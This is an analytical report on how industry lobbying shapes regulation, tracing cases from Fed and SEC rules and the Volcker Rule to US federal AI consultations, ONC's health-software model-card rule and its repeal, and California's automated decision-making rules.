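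Companies that had met officials before a proposal gained more than $4 billion in total within 30 minutes of its release, and more than $10 billion within three hours, beyond normal price movements. Their closest competitors also gained, but by less, and the difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had met officials. After final rules, companies that had commented did no better than their closest competitors that had not commented. They did outperform the wider set of competitors, but the gap was consistently significant only near the end of the three hours.

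Companies still seem to have won concessions by commenting. Libgober took 215 comments from listed companies and checked the first three requests in each against the final rule. About three quarters of the companies got at least part of what they asked for, although only 5% got all three requests in full. In the hour after a final rule's release, shares rose on average for companies that had won something and fell for those that had won nothing. Commenters and their closest competitors gained similarly, perhaps because a later start date also helps the rivals of the company that asked for it.

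A rule on debit cards illustrates why an early meeting could be worth more than a later comment. Congress had told the Fed to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. The Fed's staff could have written standards for the card networks to apply, but early on they chose a price cap and surveyed 131 banks about their costs. They proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, the median cost in the survey. Several of the Fed's own governors were uneasy about setting prices, and the proposal drew 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate. The final rule kept the price cap but raised it to about 21 cents, the 80th percentile of costs in the same survey.

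The senior staff who led the work attended more than half of the early meetings, while junior lawyers often did the first reading of the comments. Access to the early meetings was uneven even among banks. Carpenter and colleagues note that Fed officials held several individual meetings with large banks but none with a small bank while developing the debit card rule. The small banks' trade association asked for separate fee schedules to protect its members, but the Fed didn't adopt them.

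Share prices can't show whether the meetings caused the gains, because companies choose whether to seek a meeting, and those with the most to gain may be the most likely to do so. Most of the information about who was lobbying was already public when the rules came out, so investors should in principle have allowed for it. Meetings and comments are also hard to compare because Libgober tested meetings mainly against proposed rules and comments against final rules. Investors have already seen the draft by the time a final rule appears, so the final rule is less likely to surprise them. When Libgober put meetings and comments into one model, the data were too limited to separate their effects.

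### Companies whose shares fell when they won

Rising share prices suggest that a company's shareholders have gained. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a set of rules on which companies got their way but their shareholders apparently lost. The study covered 25 corporate governance rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023, and more than 6,600 comment letters. Governance rules affect how managers answer to shareholders, so the two groups may want opposite things.

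Du and colleagues used a language model to classify letters as favouring managers if they asked for less oversight of managers or more discretion for them. Over 96% of letters from listed companies favoured managers, compared with 28.7% from academics, 22.9% from institutional investors and 8.4% from individuals. The companies that wrote also tended to show signs of weak oversight. Their chief executives were more likely to chair the board, for example, and they tended to have fewer institutional shareholders, lower profits and more cash.

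To measure influence, they identified each material change in a final rule, looked up the letters that the SEC cited when explaining it, and checked whether the change matched what each letter had requested. This is stricter than counting citations, since Love found that most citations come with no change made in response. A company's letter gained 0.354 more favourable changes, net of unfavourable ones, than an academic's letter, and received 69.4% more citations.

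The companies' advantage over academics remained when Du and colleagues controlled for the length and sophistication of the letters. They suspect that the SEC gives extra weight to commenters who can afford to sue. Carpenter and colleagues found instead that technical language explains nearly all of the advantage of wealth, but they compared richer companies with poorer ones, most of which could presumably afford a lawsuit, while most academics could not. Expertise may therefore explain more of the difference among companies, and the threat of litigation more of the difference between companies and academics.

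Some companies had written in favour of managers, and the SEC cited their letters when it made changes that favoured managers. Over the three days around the final rule, those companies' shares fell by 0.718% relative to the market, while shares in companies whose letters had no such success rose by 0.676%. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference is about $139 million.

The obvious reading is that investors thought looser oversight would make these companies less valuable. On this reading, the managers had used the company's money and name to ask for something that suited them and harmed shareholders. The shares could also have fallen because investors had hoped for an even better outcome. Du and colleagues reject this second explanation because the successful companies' shares tended to rise when the SEC proposed the rules and fall when the companies submitted their comments, but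 those movements are statistically weak.

Being cited can't have caused the fall in share price, since a final rule applies to cited and uncited companies alike. Perhaps the SEC cited the companies that argued most against oversight, and their shareholders were the ones who most needed it. That would fit the researchers' explanation, but the fall would then reflect weak governance at those companies rather than the effect of winning.

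The bank shareholders in Libgober's study gained from the Fed's rules, probably because the rules threatened profits, which both managers and shareholders wanted to protect. On governance rules, the interests of managers and shareholders diverge. A regulator can learn from a company's letter what its managers want, but may have to find out separately what its shareholders think.

### The Volcker Rule, from draft to final text

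The Volcker Rule, part of Dodd-Frank, stops banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still hedge their risks and "make markets", standing ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade. A purchase made for a customer's benefit can look just like a forbidden bet, because the main difference is the trader's motive. How much business the banks had to give up would therefore depend on the definitions. In *The Volcker Rule*, Krawiec and Liu (2015) found that much of the lobbying concerned the market-making exemption.

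Congress had ordered a study to be done before the agencies wrote the rule, and a council of regulators invited comments for that study in late 2010, a year before the draft rule. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec analysed the roughly 8,000 letters the council received. Of those, 7,316, or 91%, were versions of a form letter circulated by a group of advocacy organisations. Another 515 were letters that individuals had written themselves, with an average length of 86 words. Many of these expressed fury with the banks, and hardly any proposed definitions. The letters ranged in length from the single word "regulate" to 19,500 words from the securities industry's main trade association.

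Public interest, research and labour groups wrote 14 letters averaging 3,465 words, compared with 4,027 for the industry's trade groups, but they had far fewer meetings. Krawiec counted the organisations that met five agencies about the rule between July 2010 and the publication of the draft in October 2011. Financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms made up 93% of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. People and organisations outside the industry had 31 in total, including those of Paul Volcker and the two senators who had sponsored the provision. Krawiec counted a meeting once for each organisation that attended, so these figures overstate the number of separate meetings on both sides.

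The draft drew a second wave of letters. *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*, by Claypool and Naylor, puts the total at more than 17,000. It attributes over 15,700 of them to people mobilised by Public Citizen, the advocacy group that published the article. Fortune's *Volcker Rule comments the good the bad and the ridiculous* (2012) reprinted a form letter whose signatories said the 2008 collapse had affected their families and asked for a strong rule.

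Occupy the SEC, one of the most successful commenters, was neither rich nor part of the form-letter campaign. It was an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, and its members included former finance professionals and lawyers, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*. It submitted a 325-page comment, which the agencies cited 284 times. Carpenter and colleagues compared several of its requests with the draft and the final text of December 2013.

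| Subject | 2011 draft | What Occupy the SEC wanted | 2013 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which a bank must show it is making markets | A trading desk "or other organizational unit" | No large units that combine unrelated desks | The smallest unit that trades for the bank |
| Meaning of "loan", a category with its own exemption | Any loan, lease, extension of credit or receivable | No loopholes for loans that banks trade like securities | The same list, minus securities and derivatives |
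| Employees' personal stakes in a bank's funds | No mention in the relevant clause | Count them all as the bank's own | Count them only if the bank financed them |

The first two changes made the rule stricter, broadly as the group had asked. The agencies gave their own reasons for both, mostly that the looser wording would have made evasion easier. The comment may therefore have reinforced a worry officials already had.

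The third change was narrower than Occupy the SEC had requested, although Carpenter and colleagues describe it as exactly what the group suggested. The group wanted every employee investment to count as the bank's, "regardless of the source of funds", but the final rule leaves out investments that employees make with their own money. The request still raised the comment's score for influence, because the score covers the agencies' explanation as well as the binding text, and the agencies repeated the request's wording in their explanation.

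AFR Education Fund (2018), a group that favours strict bank regulation, argues that the 2013 Volcker Rule made accommodations that let trading banks continue earlier practices. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, published when the rule came out, was more hopeful. It expected real change if regulators enforced the rule properly, even though it reported at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and only 18 with reformers. Regulators revised the rule within weeks, after community banks sued over its treatment of certain securities, and in 2020 they relaxed its limits on venture capital and securitised loans.

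The form letters had no comparable effect on the definitions, though Krawiec thinks they could have affected how much the regulators believed the public cared. But a few volunteers who understood trading desks could point to their influence on specific words in the final rule. Their success supports the idea that expertise matters more than money, although few protest movements have former bankers willing to write 325 pages unpaid.

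### From banks to AI developers

Frontier AI, like finance, has a few large companies with a great deal at stake. Each can afford to contest every definition in a rule and knows things about its own systems that outsiders don't. This could leave an AI regulator in a weaker position than the Fed, which could compare costs at 131 banks to set a debit card fee. An agency estimating the cost of testing a frontier model could ask only a handful of developers, all of which would benefit from giving a high figure.

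The banks also faced regulators with decades of experience and a statutory duty to write rules. Frontier AI has no settled regulator of that kind in the United States. A new agency would probably depend more on developers to explain the technology, and developers would have more reason to lobby over which agency regulates them and whether there should be any rules at all. Researchers might also see less of this lobbying. They know about the Volcker meetings because agencies chose to publish their logs. Share prices would also be less informative, at least for a developer whose parent company earns most of its money outside AI.

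AI developers disagree in public about how strictly governments should regulate them. The financial industry was more united on the Volcker Rule than Krawiec had expected. Hedge funds mostly lobbied for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds, even though they might have welcomed limits on banks that competed with them. Large institutional investors, whom the rule's sponsors had hoped to protect, hardly took part.

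When companies disagree, officials can check one company's claims against another's. On the debit card rule, Visa and Mastercard wanted the Fed to regulate PayPal and American Express as well, and the Fed heard both sides before deciding not to regulate them. This works only on the points in dispute. Developers that argue in public about whether AI needs a licensing system could still all ask for a narrower definition of a reportable incident.

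## US federal consultations on AI and the health-software rule

Federal agencies have asked the public about AI dozens of times, but seldom about a proposed binding rule. Many of these consultations are requests for information, which come before any draft rule. The federal health department published one about AI in the health sector (HHS, 2025). It also wrote a binding rule on predictive software in hospitals, loosened parts of it after comments, and recently decided to remove the rule's AI requirements.

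### Who comments on federal AI policy

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, four researchers at the University of Washington searched federal notices for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. Each docket was closely concerned with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

The researchers then discarded most of those comments, including 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals. They also removed extra attachments and near-identical comments. In one such pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner used almost the same text to object to copyright exceptions that they said OpenAI and Google wanted. That left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group, even though individuals sent at least 60% of all the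 comments the agencies received. The main statistical model covers only 26 of the 40 dockets, perhaps because the other 14 received no comments long enough to keep.

A language model extracted the citations from each comment. In a test on 101 comments that the researchers had annotated by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and nearly a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The researchers divided the sources into research articles, legal citations, government material and websites, which included news stories and company blogs. Websites made up more than half of the 26,540 citations.

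The researchers gave each organisation a standard industry code and grouped the codes into five types of commenter, with individuals as a sixth. The coding tool assigned the right code to 84 of 100 test organisations. It probably got the type right more often, since the five types cover about a thousand codes.

The table shows how many citations the researchers' model predicts for a comment of average length.

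| Commenter | Citations | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About eight times as many research articles |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | At least twice as many of every kind |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | Over five times as many research articles, over three times as much government material |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 3.3 times as many legal citations, 2.3 times as much government material |
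| Businesses | 4.0 | |
| Individuals | 2.5 | Fewer of every kind |

The researchers suspect that businesses and their trade associations divide the work. A developer can send a letter about its own experience and leave the statutes and case law to an association that speaks for the whole industry. If so, comparing single businesses with universities understates what the industry submits to an agency.

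More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves most, because earlier work on food companies had found that pattern. Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research papers, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

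Companies' comments contain less technical literature than other commenters' do. This counts against one version of the information-capture argument, in which companies win by overwhelming agencies with such material. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

That conclusion is fair for citations, but Wagner's theory is about volume, and the study compares comments of equal length. A company that sends 200 pages with few references could still overwhelm a small agency. The study also left out every attachment after the first because most were duplicates or supporting documents, but a company might put its cost data in a supporting document. Regulators should worry most about information that only the company has. For example, a developer that reports how often its own model failed a safety test has nothing to cite, and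 no university can check the figure.

The researchers go beyond their data when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen an agency's options, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. An advocacy group could cite forty sources of four different kinds that all support the same ban. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not examine what commenters used each citation to argue.

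The study also doesn't show whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because it measures what commenters supplied and many of the consultations never produced a regulation. Detecting an effect requires a rule with both a draft and a final text to compare.

### A label for predictive software

Hospitals keep patient records in software from companies such as Epic and Oracle. This software often includes predictive tools, such as one that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software for some Medicare programmes, so vendors that sell to hospitals have a strong reason to get certified.

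In April 2023, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023) proposed making vendors disclose how predictive tools had been built and tested. Vendors would also have to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so. ONC, the HHS office behind the proposal, wanted hospitals and doctors to judge the tools for themselves, much as shoppers judge food by its nutrition label. Such a label for an AI model is usually called a "model card". ONC didn't propose to approve tools or set a minimum accuracy.

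The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), is generally known as HTI-1. Most commenters had supported the aims of the AI provisions but disagreed about the details. A minority thought it was too early to regulate or doubted that ONC had the authority to do so. ONC kept most of the proposal but changed several provisions.

| Provision | Proposal, April 2023 | Final rule, January 2024 | Change |
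|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Any predictive tool the software "enables or interfaces with" | Only tools the vendor supplies as part of its software | Looser |
| Declaring whether the software works with such tools | Required | Dropped | Looser |
| Managing risk | Analyse, reduce and govern risks, with detailed documentation | The same practices, without the detailed documentation | Looser |
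| Public summary of risk practices | Required | Required | None |
| Definition of a predictive tool | Broad | Tidier wording, nearly the same scope | Little |
| Items of information about each tool | 14 | 31 | Stricter |
| Keeping the information current | No separate duty | A continuing duty | Stricter |
| Start date | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 | None |

The narrower coverage probably matters most. Suppose a hospital buys a tool from a start-up to predict which patients will be readmitted, and connects it to its record system. The proposal would have given the vendor of the record system duties concerning that tool, but the final rule gives it none unless it supplied the tool. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, a guide to the requirement, explains that a tool counts as supplied by the vendor if the vendor offered it to customers, even if another company developed it.

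Some commenters argued that Congress never gave ONC authority over uncertified software that merely connects to a certified product. ONC disagreed, noting that it had set requirements for decision-support software since 2010, but it also stressed that the final requirements focused on certified vendors and the products they submit. ONC gave the objectors much of what they wanted while denying that the law required it to. Agencies rarely accepted legal arguments in Shapiro's study, and a researcher coding ONC's reply would probably record another rejection. The legal objection may still have helped narrow the rule, although ONC credited the comments as a whole and was also trying to simplify the requirements for vendors.

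The declaration was a smaller loss. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a presentation on the proposal, explains that certified software would not have had to work with predictive tools, and the vendor would only have had to answer yes or no. ONC would still have learned from the answers which products were connected to predictive tools, including tools from other companies.

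ONC declined to narrow its definition of a predictive tool. Many commenters wanted it to cover only clinical decisions, and some wanted to limit it to high-risk tools or exempt hospitals that build their own. ONC reasoned that even an algorithm that schedules appointments can affect the care people receive. It also said the definition would generally cover large language models, because their training data contains the correct next word in a text, against which their accuracy can be judged. ONC tightened the wording, for example by changing "intended to support" to "supports", but called the new definition "not markedly different" from the old one.

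Hospitals that build their own tools got some of what they wanted because the rule covers only tools the vendor supplies, which usually leaves out tools a hospital builds itself. This limit has much of the effect of the exemption they asked for, which the rule does not include. Comparing only the two definitions would miss this.

The final rule also became stricter in places. According to Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation*, vendors must disclose 31 items, up from 14 in the proposal, though the two lists may divide the information differently. The 31 items include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

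The duty to keep this information current was new in the final rule. ONC explained that it added the duty partly because it had reduced the rule's scope, so vendors had fewer tools to describe but more work on each. Courts are warier of additions than of cuts, but this one seems fairly likely to pass the "logical outgrowth" test, because a proposal to inform users about software implies that the information should be up to date.

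Other commenters wanted much more. Several worried that the proposal wouldn't ensure that tools had been validated for all patient groups, and one objected that it didn't require testing for bias across them. ONC didn't add a testing requirement. It kept the disclosure it had already proposed, and answered that users would be able to see whether a tool had been tested for fairness. The rule doesn't set a standard that tools must meet or require doctors to read the label before acting on a prediction.

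Vendors did not get more time to meet the requirements for predictive tools. Some commenters asked ONC to put these tools under a separate requirement with a longer timetable. ONC extended nearly every other deadline in the rule but kept this one, because the technology was changing quickly and ONC had already reduced the work involved. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, acknowledged in Electronic Health Reporter that the scope had narrowed but complained that many of the deadlines were still too short.

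It is much harder to say which organisations obtained the changes, because ONC's discussion of these provisions refers to "several commenters" or "one commenter" without naming them. Readers can match a change to an argument but not to whoever made it. The organisations' own accounts don't settle this. AHIMA (2024), an association for people who manage health information, listed the final provisions it had supported, including the display of information to users, but ONC had proposed that from the start. The software makers gained most directly from the narrower scope, so they plausibly asked for it, but hospitals and rival tool developers could have done so too.

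### Removing the label

In December 2025, under the Trump administration, ONC proposed removing the new requirements, which had applied to vendors for less than a year. ONC's summary of the proposal, known as HTI-5, is titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* and lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that ONC proposed this because it saw no demonstrated clinical benefit from the cards and wanted to follow the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

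The first reason is somewhat doubtful, because ONC had given hospitals little time to show a benefit. It could still be right, because a label helps patients only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and HTI-1 required neither. The second reason rests on presidential policy, which a comment can hardly refute.

The comment period closed on 27 February 2026. That day, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) sent ONC a letter about the model cards, noting that HTI-1 had introduced its requirements in response to the spread of automated tools trained on health records. By August, the White House budget office was reviewing the final rule, according to WEDI (2026), a health technology association. ONC released the rule on 26 October.

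The final rule was much milder than the proposal, except on AI. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. It also postponed decisions on information blocking, the practice of improperly withholding health records (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back. But ONC still removed the requirements to provide model cards and manage the tools' risks. The $1.55 billion in savings that the department expects is for the whole rule, not for dropping the AI requirements alone (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

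The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of recommendations that it and others had made "both before and during the rulemaking process". That fits the evidence that industry does much of its lobbying before a proposal appears. The statement doesn't mention model cards, so it isn't evidence that software makers asked for their removal.

The association also welcomed ONC's decision to drop some proposals that the association had raised concerns about. Software makers evidently did not want every part of the deregulation. One possible reason is that established vendors have already paid to meet the existing criteria, while newcomers have not. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that fewer criteria will lower barriers to entry and increase competition, which established vendors may welcome less than the agency does.

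The repeal rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October 2026, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. The AI requirements are therefore still formally in force in early December, but they will have lasted only about two years. In response to the 2023 comments, ONC removed some tools from HTI-1's scope and cut some paperwork. The change of president appears to have weakened HTI-1 far more, since ONC justified the repeal by the new administration's policy and went ahead with it while retreating on much else.

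### The frontier reporting proposal of 2024

While HTI-1 required vendors to inform their customers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required frontier AI developers to inform the government. Developers would have reported quarterly on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, describing their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

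President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the department to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department never issued a final rule, so nobody can tell which of the commenters' requests it would have accepted.

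ONC had also cited Biden's order in support of HTI-1, but by the time Trump revoked the order, HTI-1 was a final rule that rested on separate health-technology statutes. To remove the model cards, the new administration had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. That process took ten months from proposal to final rule. The administration could abandon the frontier reporting proposal by not finishing it. A developer that opposes a safety rule late in a president's term may therefore gain more from delaying the rule than from any change to its wording.

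## California's rules on automated decisions, 2023 to 2025

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions after nearly two years of drafts, whereas the Commerce Department never finished its frontier reporting rule. The California regulator narrowed its rules sharply in the last few months of drafting. State law required it to explain the changes, so readers can compare the cuts with what commenters had requested.

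The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. In 2020 voters passed Proposition 24, which expanded the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and its five-member board. The amended act requires the agency to write rules that let people opt out of a business's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and find out how it works. Broadly, ADMT is software that processes personal data to make or inform decisions about people, such as a program that scores job applicants. The act doesn't define the term, so the agency had to decide how much software the rules would cover.

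The agency combined the ADMT rules with rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. In a risk assessment, a business weighs the privacy risks of a planned use of personal data against the benefits.

### Drafts and commenters

In December 2023 the board discussed a first draft covering software that merely helped people make decisions. By July 2024, before the formal comment period began, the agency had narrowed the definition to software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, the wording in CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024).

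The agency published its formal proposal on 22 November 2024 and later extended the comment deadline to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. At a board meeting on 4 April, its general counsel, Philip Laird, said that 626 commenters had sent 630 comments totaling more than 1,664 pages (CPPA, *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Public Meeting*, 2025). About 430 were letters from a consumer campaign that supported the ADMT draft, and nine came from other consumers. Industry groups sent about 165 and civil society groups sent 13.

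Industry groups outnumbered civil society groups by almost thirteen to one, but about two thirds of all comments came from the campaign supporting the draft. The agency would therefore have kept the draft if it had simply counted comments. In one letter that the CPPA (2025) published, apparently from this campaign, the writer asked the agency to resist "Big Tech's appetite for profiting from our personal info".

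In April 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency's board told staff to narrow the draft rules. Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) reported that the board voted 5–0 on 1 May to seek comments on a revised text. The second comment period ran from 9 May to 2 June, and the board adopted the rules on 24 July. The agency announced their final approval on 23 September, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

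The CPPA gave its reasons for the changes in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The table compares the two texts on four points.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | Technology used to replace or "substantially replace human decisionmaking" |
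| AI | A definition of "artificial intelligence", with duties for businesses that train it | No mention of AI |
| Behavioural advertising | Profiling people for advertising triggers the ADMT duties and a risk assessment | No such trigger, and a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer" |
| Scope of risk assessments | Includes training technology "capable of being used" for listed purposes, and profiling people in any "publicly accessible place" | Includes training technology that the business "intends to use" for listed purposes, and drawing conclusions from a person's presence in a "sensitive location" |

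### When a person is involved in the decision

Suppose a rental agency uses software to score applicants, and an employee looks at each score before choosing a tenant. The proposal would have covered the software if the score was a key factor in the employee's choice. The final rules don't cover it if the employee knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. In that case the applicants have no right under these rules to a notice, an opt-out or an explanation.

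Several organisations had asked for a narrower definition. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, had "implored" the agency to narrow it and later commended the change. ITIF (2025), another technology think tank, complained that the draft captured low-risk tools. The Future of Privacy Forum made a milder request, asking the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and focus on the highest-risk uses.

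Staff gave the board three alternatives in April, which they said they had drafted in response to the comments. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025), the broadest would have covered even technology that only assists a decision, and the narrowest only decisions made without human oversight. The board chose the middle option, technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Staff had meant this option to align with Colorado's AI law.

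However, the final rules say that technology substantially replaces human decision-making only when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". The definition is therefore close to the narrowest option, which the board hadn't chosen. The main difference is that the final rules specify what a human reviewer must know and do, so an employee who approves every score without looking doesn't count as human involvement.

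In its statement of reasons, the agency said it wanted to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time", and credited comments recommending that it align the definition with those of other jurisdictions. It also limited the ADMT duties to "significant decisions", such as whether to give someone a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of such decisions. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member, had supported all three removals in April.

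### AI and advertising

The proposal had separate duties for businesses that used personal data to train ADMT or AI. They would have had to assess the risks if the technology was capable of certain uses, including generating deepfakes, even if they didn't plan those uses. This would probably have covered many developers of general-purpose models, because such models can be used in so many ways. Under the final rules, a business must assess the risks of training only if it intends to use the technology for one of a shorter list of purposes.

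ITIF had objected that the proposal turned a privacy law into "excessive AI regulation". Mactaggart made a similar argument on the board, and other commenters asked for the test based on intent. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, later welcomed both changes in its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025). It said removing AI from the rules made them less likely to reach "broader AI systems in ways that are confusing and impractical".

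The agency said it deleted the definition of AI because the rules no longer used the term, and because the act protects personal data processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not". Its stated reason for removing the duties was to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase it repeats dozens of times in its statement of reasons. That reason could justify almost any cut, so it explains little about why the agency removed these duties.

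One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency's answers to the second round of comments, replies that ADMT includes any technology that meets the definition. That seems right, and a bank that lets a language model reject loan applications is still covered. The larger loss of coverage comes earlier, when a developer trains a model without yet knowing how its customers will use it.

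The proposal would have required businesses that profile people to target advertisements to assess the risks and let people opt out. This included even a shop that used only data on its own customers' purchases. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, told a hearing that the rules went beyond the law, according to Citizen Portal. By April, staff were proposing to remove the requirement. Mactaggart called risk assessments for advertising too burdensome, and another board member, Drew Liebert, shared the concern about businesses that use only their own data.

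The agency said it made the change to reduce the number of risk assessments, and it credited comments that objected to the wider category of "extensive profiling". It estimated that the change would free only 2% of businesses from the risk assessment rules. The figure is probably low because businesses must still assess risks if they sell personal data or share it for advertising across different companies' websites.

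### Risk assessments

The proposal would have prohibited a business from proceeding with a listed use of personal data if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final rules instead describe restricting or prohibiting such uses as the "goal" of a risk assessment, as the act itself does. The agency presented this as a clarification, but it removed an explicit ban. A business must still carry out the assessment, but it doesn't break this particular rule if it finds that the risks outweigh the benefits and proceeds anyway.

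The agency also reduced what an assessment must contain. Businesses no longer have to explain how each safeguard addresses the harms they have identified, or record how they checked automated tools for accuracy and discrimination. Consumer Reports objected that the revised draft removed "due diligence requirements". The agency again said it wanted to simplify implementation, and in some places it cited comments asking for the cuts.

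Under the original proposal, businesses would have sent the agency a shortened version of each assessment. They now submit basic facts, such as the number of assessments they carried out and the kinds of data involved, and a senior executive confirms under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The agency or the state's attorney general can still demand the full report, but the business has 30 calendar days to supply it instead of ten business days. The agency said commenters had asked for a lighter process, and that Colorado's privacy rules also allow 30 days.

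Some commenters had also argued that mandatory risk assessments violated the First Amendment by forcing businesses to speak. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) describes the revisions as an attempt to address possible constitutional problems. That is plausible, since a business has a much weaker First Amendment objection to submitting a few facts and figures than to handing over its reasoning.

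The board didn't accept every proposed cut. Staff had suggested dropping the requirement to assess the risks of profiling people at work, in education and in public places. The board asked for examples first, and the final rules keep narrower versions of the requirement. A business must assess the risks if it systematically observes workers, job applicants or students and uses software to draw conclusions about them. It must also do so if it draws certain conclusions about people from their presence in a place such as a clinic, food pantry or place of worship. The agency used comments about sensitive places when it wrote the list of places.

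### What the changes saved

The agency's estimate of direct costs to businesses fell by half, as its statement of reasons shows.

| Agency's estimate | Proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs over ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |
| Highest initial cost for a small business | $92,896 | $36,950 |
| Ongoing cost for a typical business | $26,015 | $19,750 |
| Jobs lost in the first year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
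| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

Part of the saving came from a change in the agency's assumptions that left businesses' duties the same. The agency had originally assumed that audits would take 30% less time at businesses that already followed a recognised security framework. It now applied this reduction to every business, reasoning that existing law already required reasonable security. The agency also simplified the audits, which it expected to shorten them by a further 25%, and gave smaller businesses more time to start them.

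Audits account for 71% of the remaining cost and the ADMT rules for 9%, or about $448 million. The agency expects the ADMT rules to apply to 5,233 businesses, a tenth of those it covers. It based this estimate on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, had argued in the first round that the agency was underestimating costs, and there is no obvious way to check who was right.

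Oddly, the agency raised its estimate of what the rules would save by $96 billion, even though it had simplified and delayed the audits. It said reductions in cybercrime would accumulate once the audits were fully in place, but that doesn't explain why lighter rules would prevent more crime than the original ones. The later start may account for part of the increase by moving the ten-year period into years when the agency expected larger savings.

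All of these benefits come from preventing cybercrime. The agency didn't put a dollar value on protecting people from bad automated decisions. Its list of benefits it couldn't quantify covered that protection only in general terms such as "consumer control". Its estimates therefore counted the money businesses saved when the definition of ADMT was narrowed, but no loss to the public.

### A second round with almost no effect

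In the second comment round, 70 commenters sent 575 pages in 24 days, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. Labour and consumer groups called the revised text a retreat, while technology companies still thought it was too broad. Staff concluded that the text "strikes an appropriate balance" and needed no further changes.

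The agency did make one small change. The revised text said that ADMT "includes profiling", and some commenters worried that this would cover software that profiles people without making decisions about them. One suggested adding that the profiling must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The agency disagreed, saying the text was already clear, but it added nearly the same wording.

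The agency classed the edit as non-substantial, so it didn't need another comment round. A substantial edit would have required at least 15 more days of comments. The agency also had to submit the finished package by November 2025, a year after the proposal. Laird had warned that if it missed that deadline, it would need a new notice, a new economic assessment and another 45-day comment period.

The deadline made large changes much less attractive in July than in April. It can't be the whole explanation, because more than three months remained, probably enough for one more short comment round. The agency, which turned down both sides, may simply have been satisfied with the text.

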